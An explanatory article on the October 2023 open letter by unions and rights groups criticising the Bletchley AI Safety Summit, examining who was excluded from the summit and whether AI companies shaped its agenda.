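# The October 2023 Open Letter to Rishi Sunak on the Bletchley AI Safety Summit

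## The summit, the letter and the people who signed it

The October 2023 open letter to Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, is a statement of about 300 words in which more than 100 organisations and individuals criticised his government's plans for an international summit on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI). The Trades Union Congress (TUC), the data campaign Connected by Data and the digital rights campaign Open Rights Group coordinated the letter. They released it on Monday 30 October, two days before the AI Safety Summit opened at Bletchley Park, the headquarters of Britain's codebreakers in the Second World War. The signatories said that the summit had sidelined the people most affected by AI, that it focused on remote dangers while AI was already harming people, and that the companies building the most powerful systems were trying to shape the rules.

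### What the summit was for

The summit was about frontier AI. *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the UK government's official introduction to the event, defines this as highly capable general-purpose models that can perform many kinds of task and that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. A general-purpose model can draft a contract, write software and answer a question about chemistry, whereas a narrow system does one job, such as scoring loan applications. Officials also allowed the summit to cover a few narrow systems if their capabilities were dangerous enough.

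The government picked out two of the risks that frontier AI might pose. One was misuse, such as someone using a model to help with a biological or cyber attack. The other was loss of control, where an advanced system departs from the values and intentions that people meant it to follow. The government left misinformation, discrimination and mass automation to other international bodies and to each country's domestic policy, adding that it did not mean to minimise these risks.

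Yet in the same document the government described AI safety much more broadly, as preventing and mitigating harms from AI, including economic harm to individuals. A worker wrongly sacked by an algorithm has suffered such a harm. The narrow agenda was therefore a choice about what this meeting should cover, not a result of how the government understood "safety".

The UK government had published five objectives on 4 September:

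- a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI and of the need for action;
- a process for international collaboration after the summit;
- measures that individual organisations should take to make frontier AI safer;
- areas for joint safety research, including how to evaluate what models can do;
- a showcase of how safe development would let AI do good globally.

The government limited the summit to around 100 participants to keep the discussion small and focused. Matt Clifford, one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit, added that the venue was small, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to 'about 100 attendees'* (2023). Clifford expected places to be split roughly between cabinet ministers, heads of AI companies, academics and civil society, meaning organisations outside government and business such as charities, campaign groups and trade unions. The only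 companies admitted would be those "building the most powerful models". Clifford said these were the firms that needed scrutiny, and denied that the aim was to protect them from competitors. About 150 representatives ultimately attended, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023).

On the first day, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed on the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They recognised that frontier AI could do serious, even catastrophic, harm, and resolved to study and manage the risks together. South Korea and France agreed to host the next two summits.

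### The three coordinators

The TUC is by far the largest of the three, with 48 member unions that have 5.5 million members in total. In the TUC's press release on the letter, assistant general secretary Kate Bell argued that AI already helps to decide who gets a job and who loses one, and that working people had no seat at the table where politicians and "tech bros" were discussing it.

Connected by Data, founded by Jeni Tennison, campaigns for communities to have a say over data and AI. It holds that giving each person rights over their own data is not enough, because these technologies affect people as groups. It also convenes a network of more than 40 British civil society organisations that work on data and digital rights, according to its *Annual Report 2023–24*. During summit week it tested what it was calling for on a small scale by convening a panel of 11 randomly selected members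 of the public, who followed the AI Fringe, a set of events alongside the summit, and wrote recommendations. Its spokesperson on the letter was Adam Cantwell-Corn, then senior campaigns and policy officer, who objected to the "domination of AI policy by narrow interests". Cantwell-Corn has since moved to the TUC full time to lead its AI policy.

Open Rights Group defends privacy and free expression online through public campaigns, legal action and policy work. In its *Letter to Rishi Sunak*, Abby Burke, the group's policy manager for data rights and privacy, said that British public bodies were already using AI and automated decision-making in ways that exposed citizens to error and bias on a massive scale. Neither of the other two spokespeople made this point. The letter itself contains only a trace of this criticism of the state's own use of AI, in its references to surveillance and policing.

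Little is recorded about how the three organisations produced the letter. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a well-known critic of the AI industry, wrote that the three drafted it. He found the letter in a neglected email and signed after the governments at Bletchley had agreed their declaration. The coordinators therefore seem to have sought at least some signatures by email and kept accepting them after the release.

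In the week before the summit, Connected by Data also held a private discussion, mainly for civil society organisations, on the summit's framing and the meaning of "safety". Hollis (2023), in *Connected Conversation*, reported that only the participants would receive the notes. According to the annual report, the meeting was meant to build a common understanding among the groups. It probably helped them prepare for the letter, though neither account describes it as a drafting session. Cantwell-Corn (2026), in *Adam's leaving blog*, presents the letter as one of the network's interventions.

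One clue is the wording of the signatories' demand that communities have "a powerful say", the phrase Connected by Data regularly uses to describe its own mission.

### What the signatories told Sunak

The signatories began by quoting government officials, who had written that a technological revolution would "fundamentally alter the way we live, work, and relate to one another". They then objected that the summit had "marginalised" the workers and communities whom AI affects most. Their implied argument was that if AI will change everybody's working life, people who can speak for workers belong in the discussion.

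The signatories called civil society's involvement in the summit "selective and limited". Much of the publicity used stronger language. The TUC's press release introduced this passage as being about the "exclusion" of civil society, and Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded 'missed opportunity'* reported that, according to the letter, communities and workers had no representation at all. The signatories' wording is easier to defend, because a government can invite a number of campaign groups and still be selective about which. The guest list that officials published a day later, the UK government's *AI Safety Summit: confirmed attendees* (2023), included several civil society groups, one of which, the AI Now Institute, had signed the letter.

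The signatories then made three separate complaints in a single sentence. They called the summit "a closed door event", said it was "overly focused on speculation" about existential risks (human extinction or an equally irreversible catastrophe caused by AI), and said the systems supposed to carry those risks came from "the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". Each complaint could be true without the others. A closed summit could have focused on unfair dismissal, for example. Together, the complaints suggest that talk of remote catastrophe benefits the companies, but the signatories never quite said so or explained how.

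The signatories contrasted the remote risks with harms "in the here and now". Their examples were being fired by an algorithm, being unfairly profiled for a loan because of identity or postcode, and living under "authoritarian biometric surveillance" or "discredited predictive policing", the use of software to forecast where crime will happen or who will commit it. They also objected to a handful of large technology companies squeezing out small businesses and artists and smothering innovation, which concerns market power more than what any AI system does to a person. They gave no figures or cases for any of these harms, as is normal in so short a letter.

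The signatories did not deny that AI may bring graver dangers later. They wrote that dealing with present harms "will lay the foundations for managing future risks", but this argument for tackling present harms first is contestable. Rules on automated dismissal might well build regulators' skills and habits of enforcement, but it is less obvious how they would help anyone detect a model that can assist with a biological weapon.

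The letter ends with its only demand, which is that a wide range of experts and the communities most exposed to harm must have "a powerful say and equal seat at the table", both at the summit and in "the work that has to follow". The government could hardly have changed the guest list with two days to go, so in practice the demand applied mostly to the work after the summit.

The demand is also very open-ended. The signatories named no law they wanted passed and no regulator they wanted set up. They did not ask Sunak to cancel or postpone the summit, and they did not say how many places would have been enough or who should have filled them. They also left unclear whether an equal seat meant one equal to a company's or to a government's. Anyone judging whether a later summit met the demand has to choose their own standard.

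The letter's vagueness probably helped it attract signatories who wanted different things. In *Global Summit on AI Safety* (2023), the shopworkers' union Usdaw announced its signature and called for "a proper legal framework" to protect workers' rights. Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, also signed, but in an earlier official letter he had strongly supported the government's plan to strengthen existing regulators and warned against "simplistic narratives around existential threats". A letter that proposed specific legislation might have lost one of the two. Cantwell-Corn gives a similar reason for keeping Connected by Data's network informal, which is that a formal coalition would have ruled out too many participants. Civil society groups that attended the summit were more definite. In their communiqué of 1 November, available from the Center for Democracy and Technology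 as *Post-Summit Civil Society Communique* (2023), they called outright for regulatory action.

### Who signed

Of the signatories, trade unions represented the most people, at least nominally. Besides the TUC, they included three confederations from abroad: the American Federation of Labor and Congress of Industrial Organizations (AFL-CIO), the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) and the International Trade Union Confederation (ITUC). UNI Global Union, an international federation, signed with its European arm. Individual British unions also signed, including Unite, Unison, Prospect, Usdaw and the National Union of Journalists.

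The signatories included the human rights groups Amnesty International, Liberty, Article 19, Privacy International and Access Now. Big Brother Watch, which campaigns against surveillance, also signed, as did 5Rights, which works on children's rights online, and Consumers International. Technology organisations that signed included the AI Now Institute, the Open Data Institute and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. The individual signatories included Lawrence, Marcus and Tabitha Goldstaub, a former chair of the AI Council, an independent expert committee that used to advise the government. The TUC also mentions members of the House of Lords.

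Journalists and campaigners liked to cite the unions' membership. Computer Weekly gives 12.5 million workers for the AFL-CIO, 45 million for the ETUC and 191 million for the ITUC. With the TUC's 5.5 million these come to 254 million, but the sum means very little because it counts some people more than once. For example, a shop assistant in Usdaw is counted in that union's own figure of over 350,000, in the TUC's total, and in the totals of the ETUC and the ITUC, because Usdaw belongs to the TUC and the TUC belongs to both of the others.

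Even without double counting, the total would only count people in unions whose leaders, or whose confederation's leaders, endorsed the letter. It would not show how many of those people supported it. Most of them live outside Britain, and many may never have heard of the letter. The confederations' signatures do show that organised labour took an official position at national, European and world level against the way Sunak had set up the summit, which is significant regardless of how many members they represent.

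One of two mistakes that have spread about the signatories began with the coordinators. At the top of its press release, the TUC correctly counts more than 100 "organisations, experts and campaigners", but a few lines later it refers to more than 100 "civil society organisations". UNI Global Union, Amnesty International UK and Computer Weekly all repeated the second version. The coordinators cannot have meant this, since their summary of the list includes academics and other individuals. Burke and Usdaw both described the signatories as "organisations and individuals", and Connected by Data's annual report says "over 100 signatories". The number of organisations alone may be below 100. Neither the TUC's release nor Connected by Data's version of it, *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (Cantwell-Corn), says how many signatories were organisations and how many were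 individuals.

The second mistake is to count the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, as a signatory. British Safety Council's *Working people should have say in AI* does so, and says that the AI Council signed too. All three of the coordinators' releases refer only to "individuals associated to" the AI Council, the Turing Institute and the British Computing Society. Goldstaub, a former chair of the AI Council, and Lawrence, a former member, fit that description. The institute was working with the government at the time. It hosted one of four official preparatory events on 11 October, and its name is on the guest list. That alone would not rule out its having signed, as the AI Now Institute's case shows, but the coordinators never claimed that it had.

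## Were workers and affected communities shut out?

The signatories called the summit "a closed door event", which could mean that attendance was by invitation only, that the public did not know who was coming, or that the discussions were private. All three were true, though the second only until officials published the guest list. All three are also common when governments meet, so the phrase is accurate but is not much of a criticism by itself. Whether the signatories had a real grievance depends on whom the government invited.

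### How closed the summit was

The UK government was open about limiting invitations. It had explained its limit of around 100 places, and its introduction to the event asked for people "who have already done thinking in this area". Few would expect a meeting of ministers from 28 countries to be open to everyone. But "this area" meant frontier AI, so the criterion favoured researchers who study what advanced models can do over, for example, a union official who had spent years on automated hiring.

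The secrecy about who was coming is harder to defend. About two weeks before the summit, Byline Times' *Transparency Seems to Die a Death at the Government's AI Summit* reported that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) would not release the names despite several requests. Officials replied that it was "entirely normal" not to confirm attendees so far ahead. That is reasonable for presidents and prime ministers, whose plans change late and whose movements raise security concerns, but much less so for a university or a charity. According to the UK government's record of changes to its summit page, officials added the guest list on 31 October, the day before the summit opened, so outsiders learned that it included no trade union too late to ask for one to be invited.

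The list also names organisations but not individuals. In November 2023 an MP asked for the full invitation and attendance lists, and Saqib Bhatti, answering for the UK government, pointed to the list already published. Two months later he described it more carefully, as a list of the organisations and governments that had confirmed before the summit. He said the government would publish a more detailed list "in due course" and was making sure that it complied with data protection law. The published list therefore does not show who declined an invitation. A union could have declined, but the TUC probably did not, since its representative Kate Bell complained that unions had been "denied proper representation".

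The organisers kept journalists out of the roundtables, according to Computer Weekly's review of the first day. The government did livestream the keynote speeches, and the roundtable chairs reported back on a livestream at the end of the day. Officials published written summaries the same day in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). Outsiders could learn from these what the participants had discussed, but little about who had argued for what.

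A less noticed restriction was that the summit's second day had "a separate invite list", as Matt Clifford, one of Sunak's representatives, told MPs the following week (transcript in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, 2023). Sunak chaired one track, which brought like-minded countries together with nine AI developers. The companies agreed to let governments test their next models before release. The other track was for countries only. Clifford mentioned no civil society groups in either. The government had said that some "experts" would attend on the second day, so a few independent people may have been present. But the groups that came on the first day seem to have had little or no part in the summit's most concrete agreement with the companies.

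### Who was on the guest list

The UK government's list of summit attendees has 120 entries: 46 under academia and civil society, 40 from industry, 27 governments besides the host's, and 7 multilateral organisations. It includes no trade union or union confederation. It also omits the International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for work, which unions help to govern, although the UN itself has an entry. Companies, by contrast, were listed individually and also represented by two collective bodies, techUK, the trade association for British technology firms, and the Frontier Model Forum, which four leading AI developers had set up earlier that year.

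Lack of room cannot fully explain the difference. Clifford had said that only companies building the most powerful models would be admitted, yet the list includes the cybersecurity firm Darktrace, the defence start-up Helsing, and Sony. The organisers could have given one of those places to the TUC. UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) counted 34 technology companies among the 40 industry entries, and classed 18 of them as larger, established firms.

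A better defence is that governments represented their workers at Bletchley. Michelle Donelan, the secretary of state responsible for the summit, made this argument about Scotland in a Commons debate on 9 November. When MPs complained that the government had excluded the devolved administrations, she replied that AI was not a devolved matter and that the UK government had represented the people of Scotland (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit*, 2023). But by the same reasoning, the British government also represented British companies and universities, and it still invited many of them. Of the 120 entries, 86 are neither governments nor multilateral organisations.

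Andrew Pakes, deputy general secretary of the union Prospect, which signed the letter, thought the government meant to keep unions out. In *Andrew Pakes of Prospect union on the government’s ‘narrow and restricted’ AI*, he told Davenport there was "a deliberate strategy by this government to overlook the nature of work". Davenport adds that unions had a seat at an AI summit held by the Biden administration, but does not say which one. Officials could hardly have overlooked the subject, since Parallel Parliament records that by 26 October Frances O'Grady, a Labour peer and former head of the TUC, had asked whether the summit would address hiring and firing by AI, intrusive surveillance and discrimination at work.

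However, unions were not the only group left out. In the same Commons debate, the Labour MP Kevin Brennan asked why the creative industries had no place, and Donelan answered that a two-day meeting on frontier AI could not include everybody. It seems more likely that officials chose guests for their connection to frontier AI, and thought unions had none, than that they set out to exclude organised labour. Even by that criterion, leaving unions out is open to question, because Buckley's branch of the Communication Workers Union represents people who work in technology. In *Tech workers say*, he later asked why unions had not been invited.

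The heading "academia and civil society" makes civil society's share of the list look larger than it was. Here is one way to sort the 46 entries:

| Kind of organisation | Number | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| Universities and their institutes | 19 | Berkman Center (Harvard), Blavatnik School of Government, Columbia, ETH AI Center, Institute for Advanced Study, Liverpool John Moores, Mila, National University of Cordoba, National University of Singapore, Oxford Internet Institute, Stanford Cyber Policy Institute, Stanford, Université de Montréal, University College Cork, Birmingham, Berkeley, Oxford, Southern California, Virginia |
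| Academies and public bodies | 8 | Advanced Research and Invention Agency, African Commission on Human and People's Rights, Alan Turing Institute, British Academy, Chinese Academy of Sciences, Responsible AI UK, Royal Society, Technology Innovation Institute |
| Think tanks, funders and similar bodies | 6 | Brookings Institution, Carnegie Endowment, Cohere for AI, Open Philanthropy, Partnership on AI, RAND Corporation |
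| AI safety groups | 6 | Alignment Research Center, Centre for AI Safety, Centre for Long-Term Resilience, Centre for the Governance of AI, Concordia AI, Future of Life Institute |
| Rights, accountability and participation groups | 7 | Ada Lovelace Institute, AI Now Institute, Algorithmic Justice League, Centre for Democracy and Technology, Collective Intelligence Project, Mozilla Foundation, Real ML |

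Several of these entries could be classified differently. For example, the African Commission works on human rights, but African states set it up, and Cohere for AI was the research lab of Cohere, a company listed separately under industry. Moving a few names would not change the overall balance much. Well over half of the entries are universities, academies or public bodies, and only about seven are groups that work mainly on the rights of people affected by AI, on holding its makers to account, or on giving the public a say.

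Emran Mian, the senior DSIT official who gave evidence alongside Clifford, told the committee that critics had "massively oversold" the division between civil society groups worried about present-day risks and technical organisations worried about existential ones. The guest list partly supports him, since it has slightly more rights and accountability groups than AI safety groups. But Mian was talking about which risks the guests cared about, and the signatories were also complaining about whom the guests represented. Most of the seven groups do research or policy work. They may argue well for people sacked or refused a loan because of an algorithm, but those people do not choose the groups' leaders the way union members choose theirs.

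Mozilla, through its foundation, is the only signatory on the list besides the AI Now Institute. The three coordinators are absent, as are Liberty, Privacy International and Big Brother Watch. The government did not bar all its critics, but the list supports the signatories' phrase "selective and limited". Their claim that the summit had "marginalised" workers was, if anything, too mild, because unions had no place there.

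These numbers are only a rough guide to influence, because the list doesn't show how many of the attendees came from each group or who spoke most. With only about 150 people attending, many organisations can have sent just one person. Some organisations also have more than one entry. Oxford has three, counting its school of government and its internet institute, and Google has two, counting Google DeepMind. Clifford's original idea of a rough four-way split would have given academics and civil society about half the places between them, but they have 38% of the entries.

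### Consultation before the summit

The government offered people without a place at the summit a programme of meetings that it called the road to the summit. According to the UK government, Donelan held a roundtable with "a cross-section of civil society groups" in the week before formal engagement began in early September. In October DSIT held four official events in partnership with the Alan Turing Institute, the British Academy, techUK and the Royal Society. It also worked with the British Standards Institution and the Founders Forum, a network of entrepreneurs. The government counted 24 events in its summary of the programme, including roundtables for business leaders, venture capital firms and think tanks, and said ministers had attended most of them. The public could put questions to Clifford on X on 2 October and to Donelan on LinkedIn on 16 October.

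Officials described their work with these partners as part of a "truly inclusive public dialogue". At least two of the four official events did not fit that description. The British Academy's *Possibilities of AI for the public good* (2023) records a private roundtable between DSIT officials and academic experts. The event on 17 October let techUK's members give officials their views, and the association stopped taking expressions of interest because it had received so many. The online sessions were open to everyone, but asking a minister a question on LinkedIn gives a person very little influence over an international summit.

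Unions may have taken part in some of the 24 events. The government's summary names no union, but it does not attribute views to particular participants either. If unions did take part, the summary reflects little of their concerns. It mentions bias and discrimination, and it notes a worry "among the public and certain sectors", such as the creative industries, that AI could affect jobs. It does not mention automated dismissal or the monitoring of staff, two of the unions' main complaints.

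Even a good consultation would not have met the signatories' demand for an "equal seat at the table". People consulted in October could not reply to what a company's chief executive said at the summit in November, and they depended on officials to pass on their points. The government said that the four official events would feed directly into its planning, but it had released an outline programme before the last one, which the Royal Society held on 25 October. There was still time to brief ministers, but probably not to rethink the summit's purpose.

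### The Fringe and the Forum

People left out of the Bletchley summit could also attend the AI Fringe, a series of discussions open to the public and held mostly in London from 30 October to 3 November. According to the AI Fringe's own report, its organisers wanted to take the discussion beyond frontier AI and give a platform to communities that such debates had historically neglected. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that attended both the Fringe and the summit, counted about 25 participating organisations.

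Work was on the Fringe's agenda from the start. On 30 October, the day the coordinators released the letter, the British Academy and University College London held a free debate on AI and good work. The debate was open to the public, but none of its four panellists spoke for a trade union. They came from the Institute for the Future of Work, the Publishers Association, the accounting firm PwC and the law firm Simmons & Simmons.

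The letter's coordinators had a more prominent role in the AI and Society Forum, held alongside the Fringe on 31 October at the Wellcome Collection in London. It was an unconference, where participants set much of the agenda themselves. All three coordinators were due to speak there, according to Cantwell-Corn. Connected by Data also ran a workshop where people drew up their own agenda for Bletchley (Freeguard, 2023, *What would an alternative AI Summit look like?*).

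The workshop assumed that the event is only part of a summit, because important work to bring people into agreement happens beforehand and more work follows afterwards. This partly supports the government's case. If much of the business is done in advance, unions might gain more from early and serious consultation than from a seat at a roundtable on 1 November, by which time the governments had nearly settled their declaration. But that argument holds only if unions took part in the early work, and there is no public sign that they did.

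Neither venue was a substitute for a place at the summit. The Fringe's organisers stressed that it was a separate event, so nobody at Bletchley had to consider what people said there. The civil society groups that contributed to the Fringe's report complained afterwards of "an absence of public and civil society voices in AI policy decision-making". They wanted the public to have a role in official bodies, including the new AI Safety Institute that Sunak had announced to test advanced models.

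### Criticism from inside the summit

Some of those who attended the summit agreed that too few others had been let in. On 1 November, 12 civil society attendees issued a communiqué. The seven organisations that signed were the Ada Lovelace Institute, the AI Now Institute, the Algorithmic Justice League, the Center for Democracy and Technology, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, Real ML and Responsible AI UK. The five individuals were Alondra Nelson, Camille Francois, Chinasa Okolo, Deborah Raji and Marietje Schaake. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience works on extreme risks, so it is hard to describe as a group that cares only about present harms.

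They set out three priorities for any international effort, including any new safety institutes. Researchers should examine AI systems where people use them, not only in laboratories, and should ask whether AI is the right tool for the job. Research that informs policy should be independent of industry, with regulators and researchers setting the terms on which companies give access to their systems. Governments should not use the need for more research as a reason to delay, because there was already enough evidence of harm to justify compulsory testing and transparency.

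The communiqué's signatories also admitted that theirs were "the perspectives of a limited few", because the government had invited only a small subset of the civil society groups working on AI. This is better evidence than the same complaint from an uninvited group, since invitees usually have some reason to think the selection was sound. However, the communiqué is not fully independent of the letter, because the AI Now Institute signed both, and most of the 46 organisations listed under academia and civil society did not sign the communiqué. The signatories particularly wanted more voices from outside the Global North, meaning the world's richer countries. The guest list supports them on this, since only six of the 46 organisations are based in Africa, Asia or Latin America.

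The clearest support for the unions came from Alexandra van Huffelen, the Dutch digital minister, who said after the first day's roundtables that she wanted future summits to include more trade unions, workers and "ordinary people". Much like the signatories, she argued that AI would change workplaces and healthcare, so the people affected should be able to "represent themselves". She had no obvious interest in embarrassing the hosts, and she still thought it useful for researchers, officials and companies to debate in person.

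Angela McLean, the British government's chief scientific adviser, chaired a roundtable on what scientists could do about AI safety. Reporting back on the livestream, she left inclusivity until last "because it's the most important", and said it had come up repeatedly in other people's discussions. She was thinking partly of countries and languages that AI research neglects, and she did not mention unions. But she said that decision-makers must "actually hear" the public and "not just consult", which is close to what the signatories had told Sunak two days earlier.

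## Did AI companies shape the agenda?

McLean's roundtable also warned about the concentration of power that came with the internet. The signatories had a similar worry about frontier AI companies, which they accused of trying to shape the rules. That accusation is hard to dispute, because most companies lobby on rules that affect them. A more serious charge is industry capture, where companies steer the rules or the agenda to their own advantage when the government is trying to regulate them.

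### The argument for capture

The argument runs roughly like this:

1. The summit concentrated on remote dangers from frontier AI.
2. Ministers treated the companies that build frontier AI as the experts on those dangers.
3. The companies therefore gained influence over the rules.
4. Present harms, and the companies' own market power, dropped out of the discussion.

The signatories said that the summit was too focused on remote dangers and implied that present harms were no longer on the agenda. They did not say that ministers had deferred to the companies or that the companies had got what they wanted.

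The coordinators went further in their publicity. Cantwell-Corn's press release called the summit "dominated by Big Tech", and Abby Burke of Open Rights Group told Computer Weekly that the government was letting businesses that profit from AI "set the UK's agenda". In Amnesty International's *Global UK artificial intelligence summit must not ignore severe rights harms* (2023), Damini Satija said that the agenda "clearly favours interests of the tech industry". According to Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit review*, Abeba Birhane, an adviser to the Mozilla Foundation, told the AI and Society Forum that the people who build AI promote talk of extinction, and that this talk works as a smokescreen for avoiding responsibility.

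The think tank IPPR predicted in *UK's global AI summit risks being viewed as missed opportunity by history* (2023) that without government supervision, a few firms such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon would dominate AI, raising costs and stifling small businesses.

IPPR thought the companies would gain from regulating themselves. Others suspect that large AI companies want strict rules because newcomers could not afford to follow them, a suspicion that Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the summit, describes in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*. If both lax and strict rules count as proof of capture, nothing could disprove the claim. Sunak had ruled out early legislation, so only IPPR's version fits Bletchley.

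### What the participants discussed

The programme that the UK government published on 16 October was somewhat broader than its official introduction to the summit, which focused on misuse and loss of control. Three of the programme's four roundtables on risk covered misuse, unpredictable leaps in capability, and loss of control. The fourth covered frontier AI's effects on society, including election disruption, bias, crime and global inequality. Four more roundtables dealt with what developers, national governments, the international community and scientists should do.

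Michael Birtwhistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute said in PoliticsHome's *Key Players Remain Unconvinced About The Government’s AI Safety Summit* that the original proposal was "very much about existential risk and biosecurity", and that it had widened over the summer as the government received feedback. The two official documents support his account. People outside the AI companies could evidently change the agenda a little, although Birtwhistle still thought it was largely about "models that don't exist yet".

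The summaries that the UK government published after the first day are also evidence against the claim that speculation about extinction dominated. Participants in the misuse roundtable thought the latest models already made it slightly easier for unskilled people to carry out cyber attacks or design biological or chemical weapons. The loss-of-control group agreed that current models posed no existential risk, and that it was unclear whether anyone could ever build a system that would substantially evade human control. Marietje Schaake's group, which discussed society, did call known frontier AI an "existential threat", but to democracy, human rights and equality.

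On the second day, according to the UK government, ministers discussed disinformation and deepfakes before elections, which they described as risks "already materialising". They also talked about skills and about using AI in public services.

None of the 11 published summaries mentions automated dismissal, unfair lending, biometric surveillance or predictive policing, all examples the signatories had given. Only the summary from McLean's group mentions market power, in one sentence. The signatories were therefore right that the harms they cared about had been left out, but they exaggerated how much of the summit was about human extinction.

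Some of the participants' conclusions would not have pleased the companies. The loss-of-control group thought governments might need to restrict or even pause some frontier development. McLean's group wanted the burden of proving safety to stay with the companies selling AI, and Donelan's group called company safety policies "just the baseline" and no replacement for regulation. No company employee chaired a roundtable. The closest to one was Rebecca Finlay, who ran Partnership on AI, a non-profit that large technology companies had founded. But the roundtable summaries were not binding, and the government said they were not its policy.

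### Access and capture

Ministers took the companies seriously as authorities on the danger. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, delivered at the Royal Society on 26 October, Sunak (2023) argued that leaders had a responsibility to act when so many of the biggest developers warned of extreme risks. He also said governments should not rely on the companies "marking their own homework".

Sunak chose to test models inside government instead of passing laws. He said Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate", partly because encouraging innovation was a point of principle and partly because nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. He announced the AI Safety Institute and pointed out that companies had already given Britain "privileged access to their models". A weakness of this plan is that if officials can test a model only with its developer's permission,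 ministers have a reason to stay on good terms with the developer.

The companies had access to Sunak. The *Advice Letter* (2025) from the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA), which vetted jobs taken by former ministers, lists many of his meetings. OpenAI demonstrated a model to him in February 2023. He met leading frontier AI companies at a roundtable on 24 May, and Google in May and July. The committee was looking for conflicts of interest with the technology industry, so its list cannot show whether unions got less of his time.

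The May roundtable cannot explain Sunak's reluctance to legislate, because the government had already published its white paper on light regulation in March 2023. But the companies may have persuaded him to take an interest in extreme risks, or scientists may have, or both. Downing Street's account of the roundtable mentioned "existential threats", and Sunak announced the summit about two weeks later. In between, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a public statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Sunak quoted that statement in his speech.

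The roundtable on "Responsible Capability Scaling" reflects a company's thinking more clearly. The term means that developers should decide in advance what safeguards they need before making a model more powerful. The AI company Anthropic had published a "responsible scaling policy" in September. But the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, had helped to develop the idea, so the influence was not purely commercial.

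The guest list is weaker evidence. UKTN found that 20 of the 40 industry guests had their headquarters in the United States, but so did most of the leading developers. A place at the summit let a company put its case to ministers, but capture would mean that ministers then did what the company wanted when they would otherwise have acted differently.

Evidence that AI companies shaped the agenda could include officials adopting a company's edits to the draft, ministers dropping a planned measure after a company objected, or ministers overruling their own advisers in a company's favour. No such evidence about Bletchley seems to have become public. Private lobbying often leaves few records, so the lack of evidence does not clear the government, but those who allege capture still have to show it.

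Amba Kak, executive director of the AI Now Institute, made a stronger argument on the summit's second day, when she addressed ministers and company executives as one of "woefully few" civil society voices. *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak* (Kak, 2023) objects to the assumption that larger models are the inevitable way forward. Larger models need more chips, cloud computing and data, which a handful of companies control, so a policy that takes ever larger models for granted strengthens those companies whether or not they lobbied for it or secretly influenced the agenda.

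Kak also criticised the agreement on testing models before release. She welcomed independent testing but called the voluntary consensus "fragile" until lawmakers made it binding, and she wanted enforceable consequences when tests revealed harm. She had a point. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the British institute for testing. *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026) shows that MPs were still asking that month whether companies should decide for themselves which models need independent tests. The companies have kept a freedom that legislation would have taken away, which is consistent with both regulatory capture and an honest decision not to regulate too early.

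### Jobs at AI companies

Critics of the summit found a new reason for suspicion when it emerged in October 2025 that Sunak had become a paid, part-time senior adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft, then OpenAI's largest investor. He said he would give the money to a charity he and his wife had founded.

ACOBA's *Business Appointment Application* (2025) on the Anthropic job found no suggestion that Sunak had made any decision in office in expectation of the role. He had never met the company one-to-one, and said it first approached him after he stepped down as Leader of the Opposition. The committee reached a similar conclusion about Microsoft, noting that his government had passed a competition law that could hurt the company. But it said that some of his policies could be seen as benefiting the AI industry, and that people might reasonably worry about the two companies gaining unfair access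 to government.

The committee therefore set the same main conditions for both jobs. Sunak must never use privileged information from his time in office. For two years after leaving office, he could not lobby the British government for either company, initiate contact with it on their behalf, or advise either company on British government contracts. He could advise only on strategy, economics and geopolitics, and not where this conflicted with his work as prime minister. He left office in July 2024, so the two-year limits have now expired.

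A job that Sunak took in 2025 does not prove that anyone influenced him in 2023. Companies hire former prime ministers for their knowledge, contacts and prestige, and Sunak would have been an attractive adviser even if he had regulated AI strictly. The committee's findings do not rule out influence either. The committee relied on what Sunak, the companies and the Cabinet Office told it, and it looked for decisions that favoured a particular company. A minister who vaguely expects the industry to reward politicians who help it may treat the whole industry leniently without favouring any one company.

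Two others with roles at Bletchley have since joined Anthropic. Tino Cuéllar, who chaired the roundtable on international cooperation, became the company's first chief global affairs officer in August 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy*). Matt Clifford, who had held talks with AI companies on Sunak's behalf before the summit, joined in September and handles Anthropic's relations with governments outside North America (Stan, 2026, *Matt Clifford quits ARIA*). *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK's Sovereign AI* (Darling, 2026) called such moves an "insidious corruption of public life".

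Clifford's move matters more to the capture argument than Cuéllar's because Clifford helped to organise the summit, but he moved almost three years after it. McDonald (2026), the science minister, described an official review of the move to MPs, but it dealt only with the conflict between Clifford's new job and his post as chair of a public research agency. All these appointments are better evidence that Anthropic is well connected now than that it controlled the summit's agenda.

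### The case for looking ahead

The capture argument also depends on the extreme risks being mostly a distraction, and many people with no stake in the companies disagreed. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of a standard AI textbook, warned before the summit that humanity might succeed in building something cleverer than itself and lose control of it. Yoshua Bengio, a professor in Montreal, and Geoffrey Hinton, who had recently left Google, signed the statement that Sunak quoted. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it too, but that doesn't mean the industry invented the scientists' concern.

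The companies disagreed about how dangerous AI was. Martin recalls that Meta, the owner of Facebook, sent its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, and its head of global affairs, Nick Clegg, to argue that the dangers were relatively mild. That counts against the idea that the industry as a whole was using talk of extinction as a distraction.

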